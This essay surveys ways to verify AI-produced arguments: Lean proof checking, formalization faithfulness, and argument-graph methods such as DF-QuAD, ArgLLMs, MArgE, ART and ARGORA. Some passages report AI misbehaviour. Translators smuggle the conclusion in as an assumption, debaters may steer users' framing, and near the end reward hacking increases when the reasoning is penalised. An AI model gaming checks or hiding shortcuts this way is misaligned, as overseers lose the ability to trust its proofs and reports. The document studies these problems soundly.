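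A model that writes a proof must not be able to change what the checker checks. Otherwise it could prove an easier statement, leave a gap or add a convenient assumption. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a prover that prevents this by fixing the statement in advance, rejecting proofs with gaps and allowing only assumptions on an approved list. It proves properties of programs written in the Rust programming language after another tool translates them into Lean. The proofs are about the translated programs, so the researchers also run both versions on the same inputs to check that they behave alike.

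People still have to judge informally whether the formal statement means what they wanted to know. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set reaches a maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded.) A Lean version that omits the condition that the set is not empty looks almost identical and is accepted as well-formed, but it is false because an empty set has no point where the maximum could occur. In a pilot study with graduate-level mathematics, 19% of the formal statements that a leading system produced differed in meaning from the originals.

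No software can fully close this gap. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that a program can compare two formulas with each other, but only the user knows what the original request was meant to cover. A person therefore has to read the formal statement, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote them in Lean, and the human author checked the main definitions and statements. The paper lists what the Lean proofs assume, including some results from earlier papers. A reader who accepts those assumptions and the definitions does not have to trust the agents.

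### Turning ordinary arguments into logic

Most debates are not about mathematics, so someone has to translate the debaters' sentences into logical formulas before a proof checker can check them. The checker can't detect a mistake in the translation or a false premise. It would accept a valid proof that the crane may cross, based on the weight in its papers, even if that weight were wrong.

*FOL-Proof* (2026) measured how often models translate correctly. In its hardest test, 692 of the models' 3,000 translations (23.1%) matched the reference translation. Another 1,288 were malformed and unusable, and about 60% of the well-formed translations did not match. On three easier collections, between 66.1% and 73.6% matched.

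Malformed translations do little harm, because software rejects them. The danger comes from formulas that are well formed but mean something else. "Some inspector checked every bridge" may mean that one inspector checked them all:

$$\exists x\,\bigl(\text{Inspector}(x)\wedge\forall y\,(\text{Bridge}(y)\to\text{Checked}(x,y))\bigr)$$

It may also mean that each bridge had an inspector, possibly a different one each time:

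$$\forall y\,\bigl(\text{Bridge}(y)\to\exists x\,(\text{Inspector}(x)\wedge\text{Checked}(x,y))\bigr)$$

Some of the wrong translations that passed validation in *FOL-Proof* used one of these two patterns in place of the other. English allows both readings, so a mismatch with the reference is not always a clear error, but a proof about one reading doesn't show whether the same result holds for the other.

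A translator can also cheat. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts the possible errors into invented assumptions, mistranslations and omissions. In the most blatant case, a model adds the conclusion as an assumption, so the proof is trivial and the checker accepts it. To detect such errors, the researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to compare the formulas with the original text. This may work well, but it again relies on a model's judgment.

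Translating an argument into logical formulas, even carefully, may show that the argument is incomplete. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), models often concluded that one legal text followed from another when it did not, because they relied on assumptions the text didn't state. A logic solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas, more often found that there was too little information to decide, though its answers were valid only for the formulas it received. A finding of too little information would be useful in a debate, because the debaters would have to state the missing assumption and the opponent could then attack it.

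### Claims that no source settles

Some claims can't be checked in any of these ways. Khan and colleagues note that a strong model may have knowledge from its training that it can't easily cite. It may have learned a pattern from thousands of documents, none of which states that pattern. An outsider can then judge the claim only by the model's record on similar questions.

If Alice and Bob debate whether the bridge will need replacing within ten years, an outsider can check the inspection reports they quote and rerun their calculations of how fast the steel is corroding. But nobody can compare the forecast itself with the outcome until long after the owner has had to decide.

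Evidence may never settle value judgments. The judge who thought a margin of one tonne per axle was too thin accepted every measurement and disagreed about how much risk is acceptable. Michael and colleagues warn that debate may work differently on political and ethical questions than it did on their stories. In their experiment, the right answer was the one the question's author had marked, but for a real user it may depend on that person's values and goals. Debaters would need to learn about these, and Michael and colleagues worry that the debaters could then talk the user into framing the question in a way that works against the user's interests.

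Irving and colleagues also say that success with cats and dogs would not show that debate can persuade people to abandon a mistaken moral reaction. They suggest choosing a subject on which people's first answers tend to be biased, and measuring whether longer debates reduce the bias.

For questions that the debaters can't settle, Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that Alaska doesn't offset. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but they might miss a case where a debater should have admitted ignorance and instead gave a confident answer that the opponent couldn't refute.

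## How can a verdict be computed from an argument graph?

Checking quotations, running programs and verifying proofs produces results that someone still has to weigh against each other. In the debates described so far, a judge did this, and nobody else could repeat the judge's decision step by step. Researchers in computational argumentation, a field that represents disputes as graphs, propose replacing that decision with a fixed formula that calculates a verdict from the arguments, which models still write.

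### Arguments that attack each other

Phan Minh Dung proposed the simplest argument graphs in 1995. They contain arguments and attacks, and nothing else. The calculation ignores the wording of the arguments and uses only the pattern of attacks. The crane debate gives a small example:

- **A:** The crane can cross, because it is under the bridge's 40-tonne limit.
- **B:** The load on a single axle could still crack the bridge.
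- **C:** The load on each axle is under the limit too.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, give the standard definitions. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. It defends an argument if some member of the set attacks each of that argument's attackers. The most cautious set of acceptable arguments, called the grounded extension, comes from starting with nothing and repeatedly collecting whatever the current set defends:

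$$E_0=\varnothing,\qquad E_1=\{C\},\qquad E_2=\{A,C\},\qquad E_3=\{A,C\}.$$

C enters the set first because nothing attacks it. C defends A by attacking B, so A enters next. The set then stops growing, and the verdict is that the crane can cross. If Alice had not replied to Bob, the grounded extension would have contained only B, and she would have lost.

Some graphs have no such clear result. If two inspection reports contradict each other, they attack each other, so neither is free of attack and the grounded extension is empty. But each report also defends itself by attacking the other, so more permissive rules accept either one as a possible position. A "credulous" rule accepts any argument that belongs to at least one acceptable set, while a "sceptical" rule accepts only those that belong to all of them. Someone has to choose a rule before computing a verdict from the graph.

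### Adding support and strength

Dung's graphs cannot show that one argument supports another, or that one objection is stronger than another. Bipolar argumentation frameworks add support links, and quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks also add base scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, define the quantitative kind by its four parts:

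- $\mathcal{A}$, a set of arguments, which includes the claim in dispute
- $\mathcal{R}^-$, the attack links
- $\mathcal{R}^+$, the support links, none of which may also be an attack link
- $\tau$, a function that gives every argument a base score from 0 to 1

A gradual semantics then calculates a final strength for every argument. Freedman and colleagues use DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016. It first combines the strengths $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of an argument's attackers into one number:

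$$F(v_1,\dots,v_n)=1-(1-v_1)(1-v_2)\cdots(1-v_n).$$

If there are no attackers, the number is 0. The same formula combines the supporters. With $v_0$ for the argument's base score, $v_a$ for the combined attack and $v_s$ for the combined support, the final strength is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0\,(v_a-v_s) & \text{if } v_a>v_s\\ v_0 & \text{if } v_a=v_s\\ v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a) & \text{if } v_s>v_a.\end{cases}$$

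Stronger attacks move an argument's score towards 0, and stronger support moves it towards 1. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score, so the calculation starts with these arguments and works up to the claim.

Freedman and colleagues illustrate their system with the claim "Kepler's works were once banned in Spain". A language model wrote a supporting argument, that the works were once controversial, and scored it 0.85. It also wrote an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records, and scored that 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its final strength is

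$$0.5+(1-0.5)(0.85-0.70)=0.575.$$

The system calls a claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, so the verdict is "true".

The figure in the paper gives 0.75 instead. Solving $v_0+0.15\,(1-v_0)=0.75$ gives a base score of about 0.71, so the figure fits the formula if the claim started at that score rather than at 0.5. This is plausible because in one version of the system the model scores the claim as well as the arguments. The claim would then have counted as true before the system considered any arguments, and the two arguments would have raised its score by only 0.04.

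Anyone who does this arithmetic on the same graph will get the same answer, whereas a model judge may rule differently on a second reading. But a model asked to write the arguments again might produce different ones with different scores.

The crane debate needs two levels of calculation. Suppose the claim that the crane can cross has a base score of 0.5. The 40-tonne limit supports the claim and Bob's point about the axles attacks it, each with a base score of 0.8. Without Alice's reply, the two cancel out and the claim stays at 0.5, which is not enough for "true". Her reply attacks Bob's point with a base score of 0.9, which lowers his point to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The claim then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.08) = 0.86.

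A reader who disagrees with an input can change it and recalculate. In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user who noticed a fallacy in that argument could lower its score to 0.5, which would change the verdict to "true". Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument on the claim's side cannot lower the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of an argument on the other side cannot increase it. An argument is on the claim's side if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, as the path from Alice's reply does. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive version in which users can also add their own arguments.

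### Argumentative language models

Freedman and colleagues call their system an argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM. It works in four steps:

1. **Generate.** A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. In the two-level version, it then writes one for and one against each of these, which makes seven statements including the claim.
2. **Score.** The same model rates each argument from 0 to 100% for accuracy and for how well it supports or refutes its target. The claim either starts at 0.5 or also gets a score from the model.
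3. **Calculate.** DF-QuAD works out the claim's final strength.
4. **Decide.** The claim is true if that strength is above 0.5, and false otherwise.

The same model writes both sides, and neither side is rewarded for winning. The tests therefore measure how well the method sorts true claims from false ones, not how it would work with trained debaters.

Each of the three test sets has 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical licensing exams. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts from one-level ArgLLMs, direct answers, and chain-of-thought, where the model reasons in writing before it answers.

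| Claims | Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM, claim at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model scores claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim | Gemma 2 9B | 78 | 78 | 68 | 73 |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 68 | 64 | 62 | 68 |
| StrategyClaim | Gemma 2 9B | 71 | 72 | 65 | 71 |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 | 74 |
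| MedClaim | Mixtral | 60 | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MedClaim | Gemma 2 9B | 61 | 62 | 57 | 60 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 | 83 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier. ArgLLMs performed about as well as the alternatives when the model set the claim's starting score, with better results for some models and worse for others. They usually performed worse when the claim started at 0.5.

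Averaged over the seven main models and three sets of claims, ArgLLMs were 60.4% accurate with a neutral claim and 66.0% with a scored one, compared with 66.4% for direct answers and 68.1% for chain-of-thought. Freedman and colleagues also tried asking the model for its confidence in the claim and accepting anything above 50%, which averaged 65.7%. With a scored claim, the arguments therefore added only 0.3 points to the accuracy of the model's own opinion. A second level of arguments raised the average by about a point with a neutral claim and lowered it by about a point with a scored one.

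The case for ArgLLMs is that anyone can recalculate their verdicts, with little loss of accuracy. The loss is small only if the model scores the claim itself, and then much of the verdict comes from that one score, which no argument supports. How models produce such scores therefore matters, and *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares four methods of obtaining them.

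Han and colleagues tested ArgLLMs again in 2026, with a much newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and different tasks. The model read 2,186 examples drawn from real debates, court arguments and online discussions, and had to predict the outcome, such as which side gained more support from the audience. ArgLLMs were right 65.7% of the time with one level of arguments and 64.6% with two, compared with 74.4% for direct answers. They started each claim at 0.5, the version that had also done worse in 2024.

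Later variants keep DF-QuAD but change how it is used. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, a claim can have any number of supporters and attackers, and the final strength can also give the verdict "uncertain". *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) replaces the claim with a decision option, so the calculation measures how good the option is rather than whether a claim is true.

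### Merging arguments from several models

One model may miss an argument that another would find, so *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines arguments from three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini. Each model writes up to three arguments about the claim and chooses whether they support or attack it, so a model that finds no objection need not invent one. In the two-level version, the models do the same for each of those arguments. The system then joins the models' graphs at the claim and can merge arguments with nearly the same meaning.

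GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, labels every argument on a seven-step scale from "uncertain" (0.05) to "certain" (0.95). DF-QuAD then calculates the verdict as before. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models alone | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| MArgE, one level, claim at 0.5 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
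| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| MArgE, two levels, GPT-4o mini scores claim | 83.7 | 80.4 | 73.3 |

Having GPT-4o mini score the claim raised accuracy by about 13 points on average, far more than any other design choice. With that score included, MArgE did better than GPT-4o mini alone on two sets of claims and worse on the medical ones. Ng and colleagues suggest that the small models lacked the medical knowledge to generate good arguments.

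They also compared MArgE with judged debate in the style of Khan and colleagues, using two of the small models as debaters and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Two-level MArgE beat every debate on StrategyClaim and MedClaim. On TruthfulClaim, debates between Llama and Phi were right 59.4% to 84.2% of the time, while one-level MArgE with the same two models was right 81.8% of the time.

Debates scored highest when Llama defended the correct answer. A user who doesn't know the answer can't assign Llama to the correct side, so the average of the four debate set-ups, 73.6%, is a fairer comparison than the highest figure. MArgE avoids this problem because each model argues for its own answer.

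### When a judge model sets the scores

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, doubt that a model can score arguments consistently when it sees them one at a time. In their system, called Adaptive Reasoning Trees, a judge model also compares every supporting argument with every attacking one and picks the more persuasive. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating players from the results of their matches, turns these picks into relative strengths. It assumes that argument *a* beats argument *b* with probability

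$$P(a\text{ beats }b)=\frac{\theta_a}{\theta_a+\theta_b},$$

where $\theta$ is an argument's relative strength. The system averages each argument's $\theta$ with its ordinary score and feeds the result into DF-QuAD.

In the main tests, each claim had one supporter and one attacker, so there was only one match. The winner gets a $\theta$ of 1 and the loser gets 0. After the averaging, the winner's score is at least 0.5 and the loser's is at most 0.5. If the claim starts at 0.5 and the judge doesn't declare a tie, the judge's choice effectively decides the verdict. Anyone can still repeat the calculation, but it only adds a number to the judge's choice.

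A reader can find mistakes by repeating the calculation. In one of Wadhwa and colleagues' examples, two arguments start with equal scores and change to 0.7 and 0.4 after the comparison. The paper reports that this moves the claim from 0.5 to 0.8. DF-QuAD gives 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.65. Both scores make the verdict "true", but a reader could not check a judge's stated confidence like this.

Wadhwa and colleagues used the same three kinds of claims as Freedman and colleagues. With Llama 3.3 70B writing and judging the arguments, the results were:

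| Claims | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ArgLLM | ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | 81.6% | 83.6% | 68.4% | 79.4% |
| Several reasoning steps | 81.0% | 82.4% | 68.4% | 75.8% |
| Medical | 76.0% | 74.3% | 67.7% | 69.0% |

The comparisons helped, but the model still did better without any graph. When a small model wrote the arguments and the 70B model judged them, ART was more accurate than the small model alone but less accurate than the 70B model alone. Llama 3.1 8B was right about 63.0% of the misconceptions when it answered directly and 75.6% with ART, while the 70B model answered 81.6% correctly by itself. Adding a second level of arguments to ART lowered the 70B model's accuracy to between 56% and 63%.

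Han and colleagues' method for handling conflicting web pages treats passages as arguments and has the more credible of two contradictory passages attack the other. A model makes the final decision. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A headline described a burn, but a passage from the same report attributed the hole to a tear caused by vomiting. The passage had a credibility score of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the grounded extension excluded the headline.

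DeepSeek-V4-Flash then received all the passages, their scores and the list of accepted ones, and correctly answered "no". It had answered "yes" when given only the passages. But the model could have answered without using the list, so an outsider can't reproduce its answer just by recalculating the grounded extension.

The systems therefore differ in how much they leave to the formula:

| System | Who scores the arguments | What produces the verdict |
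|---|---|---|
| ArgLLM | The model that wrote them | DF-QuAD |
| MArgE | GPT-4o mini | DF-QuAD |
| ART | A judge model, partly by comparing them in pairs | DF-QuAD, but with one argument on each side the judge's pick usually decides |
| Han and colleagues' method for web pages | A model that rates credibility | A language model that also sees which passages the graph accepts |

### A formula and a judge with the same arguments

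Han and colleagues also designed a method for debates that still calculates the verdict. A language model writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the transcript. It scores every argument and, separately, how strongly that argument bears on its target. DF-QuAD then multiplies each argument's strength by the weight of its link. The claim's base score comes from a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

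This method was right on 78.4% of the 2,186 examples, compared with 77.0% for the decision model alone. The gain came mostly from cases where the decision model was unsure. When that model was at least 80% confident, the calculation corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 33 new ones.

The researchers then had a language model judge the same arguments. It was right 73.9% of the time when it read only the text of the arguments, and 75.1% when it also saw the links, the scores and the decision model's opinion. The formula, given the same information, was about three points more accurate than the judge. This is the most direct evidence that replacing a model judge with a calculation need not reduce accuracy. However, the task was to predict audience votes, court rulings and similar outcomes, and a side can win an audience vote with a false claim.

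### The same graph under another formula

DF-QuAD is only one of many formulas. Most of them combine two choices, as *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) explains: how to add up the attackers and supporters, and how far the total should move the base score. Nico Potyka's quadratic energy model, from 2018, subtracts the sum of the attackers' strengths from the sum of the supporters' strengths to get a number *E*. It then moves the base score towards 1 if *E* is positive and towards 0 if *E* is negative, covering this fraction of the distance:

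$$h=\frac{E^2}{1+E^2}.$$

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one strong attacker, with a score of 0.9, and three weak supporters, with scores of 0.4 each. The two formulas give opposite verdicts:

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Combined support | 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 | 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2 |
| Combined attack | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Final strength of the claim | 0.442 | 0.541 |
| Verdict | False | True |

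Under DF-QuAD, combined support cannot exceed 1, so each extra supporter adds less than the one before, and it would take five such supporters to outweigh the attacker. Quadratic energy adds each supporter's strength in full. Neither formula accounts for whether the three supporters are separate pieces of evidence or the same point in different words.

*Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) shows that both formulas can also give odd results. Under DF-QuAD, one supporter with a strength of 1 cancels out any number of attackers with a strength of 1. Quadratic energy uses only the difference between the supporters' total strength and the attackers' total strength. A claim that starts at 1 therefore falls to 0.2 whether it has two attackers with a strength of 1 and no supporters, or seven such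 attackers and five such supporters, even though the sides are almost balanced in the second case.

Alfano and colleagues propose formulas that take the total amount of argument into account. In the case with seven attackers and five supporters, one version gives 0.9 and another gives 0.75. Alfano and colleagues leave the choice between them to the user.

Different formulas often give the same verdict even when they give different strengths. In another of Alfano and colleagues' examples, about the effect of AI on jobs, three formulas give one claim strengths of 0.19, 0.37 and 0.41, so the verdict is "false" under all three at a threshold of 0.5. With one supporter, one attacker and a neutral claim, DF-QuAD and quadratic energy always give the same verdict, because it depends only on which argument has the higher score. Freedman and colleagues' results for that version are therefore identical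 under both formulas.

Larger graphs create more opportunities for different semantics to give different results. When Ng and colleagues replaced DF-QuAD with quadratic energy in MArgE, accuracy fell by as much as 5.8 points, from 82.4% to 76.6%, so at least 5.8% of the verdicts must have changed in that case. The treatment of ties can also matter, since ArgLLMs label a claim false if its final strength is exactly 0.5, while MArgE labels it true.

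A developer who tries several formulas and reports the most convenient one could therefore influence the verdict without changing any argument or score. Choosing the formula before seeing the graph prevents this. A reader can also run the published graph through other formulas to see whether the verdict changes. With a neutral starting score, the claim about Kepler scores 0.575 under DF-QuAD and 0.511 under quadratic energy, which is still "true" but only barely.

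## Which argument decided the verdict, and does that explain the model?

Anyone who disputes a verdict will want to know which argument it depended on, and this is hard to tell from a transcript. The engineer could delete Alice's reply about the axle limit and ask the judge to rule again. But a model judge may rule differently on a second reading of the same words, so a new verdict would not prove that the reply had mattered. With an argument graph, the engineer can remove only the reply and repeat the calculation.

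The claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works started at 0.5 and ended at 0.575, with a supporting argument scored 0.85 and an attacking one scored 0.70. Without the supporter, the claim falls to

$$0.5-0.5\times 0.70=0.15,$$

and without the attacker it rises to

$$0.5+0.5\times 0.85=0.925.$$

The verdict "true" therefore depends on the supporter. The crane graph has one more level:

| Argument removed | Final strength of "the crane can cross" |
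|---|---|
| None | 0.86 |
| The 40-tonne limit | 0.46 |
| Bob's point about the axles | 0.90 |
| Alice's reply about the axle limit | 0.50 |

The claim counts as true only if its final score is above 0.5, so Alice needs both of her arguments to win. Bob's point has little effect on the score, but only because Alice's reply has already weakened it. If the engineer rejected that reply, Bob's point would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.5.

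### How ARGORA measures influence

ARGORA, which Jin and colleagues released in January 2026, automates this test for multi-agent discussions. It works as follows:

1. A coordinating model, the orchestrator, reads the question and writes separate instructions for several expert models.
2. Each expert answers the question. Each answer becomes the root of its own tree.
3. The experts add arguments that support or attack the answers, and further arguments about those, in up to three levels.
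4. A filter discards arguments that nearly repeat others.
5. The orchestrator gives every argument a base score, and a formula such as DF-QuAD calculates the final strengths. The answer with the strongest root wins.
6. The system deletes one link at a time and recalculates the root.

If $\sigma(m)$ is the strength of an answer *m*, and $\sigma^{\ominus x}(m)$ is its strength after deleting the link from argument *x* to the argument above it, the influence of *x* is

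$$\Delta(x)=\sigma(m)-\sigma^{\ominus x}(m).$$

The number is positive if *x* helped the answer and negative if it hurt. In the Kepler example, the supporter's influence is +0.425 and the attacker's is −0.35. Deleting a link also cuts off everything below it, so the influence of Bob's point includes the effect of Alice's reply to it. ARGORA reports the most influential argument directly under the answer, the most influential one anywhere in the tree, and the most decisive chain from the bottom of the tree to the root.

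The filter matters because repetition can hide an argument's influence. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has two supporters, each with a score of 0.9, that make the same point in different words. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.995. Deleting either supporter lowers it only to 0.95, so each seems to have an influence of 0.045, although deleting both would return the claim to 0.5. ARGORA tries to prevent this by measuring how similar the statements are in meaning. It first drops candidates too close to arguments one level up, then those too close to others under the same parent. If every candidate fails the first check, it keeps the least similar one.

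Two arguments can still each be enough to decide the verdict, and deleting one link at a time will then understate the influence of both. Jin and colleagues leave larger changes to future work. Whether an argument decided the verdict also depends on the winner's lead over the next answer. An argument with an influence of 0.06 decides the outcome if the winner leads by 0.05, but not if it leads by 0.4.

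### Does the graph correct mistakes?

Jin and colleagues tested ARGORA with three experts, all GPT-4o mini, and compared it with four baselines. In the baselines, the same model answered directly or with a reasoning prompt, either once or by majority vote over three attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before an optional correction step.

| Benchmark | Questions | Best baseline | ARGORA |
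|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 500 | 61.8 | 63.8 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2 | 81.2 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 198 | 45.9 | 45.0 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8 | 56.4 |

ARGORA beat the best baseline on four benchmarks, tied on one and lost narrowly on two. Most of the differences are small, and the gain on murder mysteries, for example, is eight questions. ARGORA also needs many more model calls than a vote over three attempts. The researchers ran everything at temperature 0, which suppresses random variation, so repeated attempts differed less and voting over them could help less.

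A more specific measure compares the answer that had the highest base score with the answer that won after the formula had counted the arguments. Jin and colleagues subtract the newly introduced errors from the corrected ones and divide by the number of questions on which the experts disagreed:

$$\text{net reversal efficiency}=\frac{\text{corrected}-\text{introduced}}{\text{disagreements}}.$$

If the experts disagreed on 100 questions, and the arguments corrected 20 errors and introduced 12, the result would be +0.08. The actual result was positive on six of the seven benchmarks and negative on object placement. The arguments therefore usually improved on the orchestrator's initial assessment of the answers, which is better than ArgLLMs did when the model scored the claim itself.

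The winning margins were often small. When the experts had proposed both right and wrong answers, the strongest right answer scored higher than the strongest wrong one by an average of 0.269 on TruthfulQA and 0.186 on MedQA. On the other benchmarks the average lead was at most 0.045, and on team allocation the wrong answers were slightly stronger. A small change in the scores could reverse many of these verdicts.

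Jin and colleagues also gave ARGORA a fabricated report of a ransomware attack, with inconsistencies they had planted. For example, the attackers' web address contained the victim's name, which the group supposedly behind the attack would have avoided. ARGORA's three experts, running on the fairly small model Qwen3-14B, found four such problems and called the report fabricated. Qwen3-14B on its own called it real, as did GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is a single case, but it illustrates how a reader can use the graph to check each problem against the report.

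### When a judge overrules the graph

The optional correction step reintroduces a judge. The orchestrator receives the experts' answers and a shortened transcript, without the graph or its scores, and assigns a confidence to each answer. ARGORA then converts the graph's strengths and the orchestrator's confidences into shares that add up to 100%.

Suppose the graph gives answer A 55% and answer B 45%, while the judge gives A 20% and B 80%. The judge's top share is 25 points higher than the graph's. If that difference reaches a set threshold, ARGORA searches for a single link whose deletion would make B win. It scores each such deletion on how close it brings the shares to the judge's and how little it changes the other strengths. If the best deletion has a better combined score than leaving the graph unchanged, B becomes the final answer.

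ARGORA deletes the argument because the judge prefers the other answer, not because anyone has found a fault in it, so the edited graph justifies a decision already made. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that this step may undermine the structure that makes the system interpretable. ARGORA's automatic report records overrides, so a reader can recover the original verdict, but the reason for the change is a confidence score that nobody can recalculate. The judge is also the model that set the base scores, so it may repeat its own mistakes.

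The override changed accuracy under DF-QuAD by at most half a percentage point. It raised accuracy on two benchmarks, lowered it on one and made no difference on four. A user who wants a verdict that others can check would lose very little accuracy by switching the override off.

### Changing the graph to contest a verdict

A verdict is contestable if a user can change the part of the reasoning they dispute and the result shifts in a predictable direction. Arguing with a chatbot doesn't guarantee this, because its answer may stay the same after a good objection or change after a bad one.

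Freedman and colleagues define two forms of contestability, and DF-QuAD satisfies both. Base score contestability is the guarantee mentioned earlier, that raising an argument's base score cannot move the claim's strength against that argument's side. Argument relation contestability means that when a user adds a new argument to the graph, it cannot move the claim's strength against its own side.

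These properties prevent a claim's strength from changing in the wrong direction, but they don't require it to change. If a claim already has an attacker with a strength of 1, the combined attack under DF-QuAD is 1, and a user's additional objection has no effect, however good it is. Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require the claim's strength to change.

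The guarantees also depend on the graph being a tree, in which each argument has only one path to the claim. In other graphs, an argument could support the claim by one path and attack it by another, so raising the argument's score could strengthen or weaken the claim.

Sometimes a user accepts an argument but thinks it has little to do with the claim. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, deal with this by giving each link a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument it carries. That Kepler's works were controversial may be true without telling us much about Spain. If a user lowers the weight of that link from 1 to 0.5, the combined support falls to 0.425, and the claim ends at

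$$0.5-0.5\times(0.70-0.425)\approx 0.36,$$

which reverses the verdict.

Yin and colleagues prove that these weights have sensible effects under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and two other formulas. A link with weight 0 has no effect, and an argument whose incoming links all have weight 0 keeps its base score. A new link can affect only the arguments it leads to. In graphs without loops, raising the weight of an attack cannot strengthen the attacked argument, and raising the weight of a support cannot weaken the supported argument.

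Yin and colleagues then reverse the problem by asking which weights would give the claim a particular strength. Their method calculates how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight, adjusts the weights slightly toward the target, and repeats. For example, lowering the attacker's weight from 1 to about 0.93 would be enough to raise the Kepler claim to 0.6. The method worked on artificial graphs built to resemble recommender systems and neural networks, but they did not test it on arguments written by language models.

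Starting from the desired result makes sense for a recommender system, which should give users what they want. For a factual claim, the same method would help someone with a stake in the answer find the smallest change that produces the answer they want. Contestability guarantees that the graph will respond to a user, whether or not the user is right. Changing the graph also doesn't change the language model, so the model may make the same mistake in the next graph.

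### Do we need to know why a model gave an answer?

Cakar and Kristensson think we should ask AI for explanations in the form of checkable arguments. They write that we can't observe the neural processes behind a person's decision, yet society functions because people can give arguments and evidence that others can examine. They want to treat AI the same way. The alternative is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a model's internal components produce its outputs. They think this goal gets further away as models grow more complex. They also object that popular methods for explaining a model's output afterwards don't imply that the output is correct. They think a good check should work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the argument.

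This is persuasive when the argument contains everything needed to check it, since a reader who can verify a proof doesn't need to know what led the model to it. It is less persuasive when the argument may leave something out. An engineer who hears a consultant's case for letting the crane cross will check the figures. She can't search for every fact the consultant might have omitted, so she will also want to know who is paying the consultant, which could reveal a motive to omit one. For a model, comparable evidence has to come from its training, behaviour or internals.

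Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations because the verdict is calculated from them, just as a decision tree's output follows from its rules. The graphs do explain the calculation, but Freedman and colleagues also criticise language models for being unable to explain their outputs in a way that reflects their own "reasoning" and knowledge, and the graph doesn't fix that. A language model wrote both arguments about Kepler and chose their scores. It may have assessed each argument on its merits, or it may have leaned towards "true" from the start and scored the arguments to match. Either process would produce the same graph, verdict and influence scores.

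The graph therefore justifies the answer without showing why the model gave it. Jin and colleagues claim only that deleting links traces influence within the explicit mechanism the graph defines. That may be enough for an engineer who can check the arguments herself, but it doesn't tell her whether the model would treat the next bridge the same way, because that depends on what made it choose those arguments and scores.

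When debaters are assigned sides, the reasons they give are not supposed to explain their own opinions. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that winning was the primary objective, that they should use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and that they could not concede. A debater assigned the opposite statement would have argued the opposite case. A graph built from a debater's speeches could still show which argument decided the verdict, but the debater made its arguments because of its instructions.

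### When training changes what a model admits

Training can also drive a model's stated reasons and its actions apart. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking here means taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

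- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
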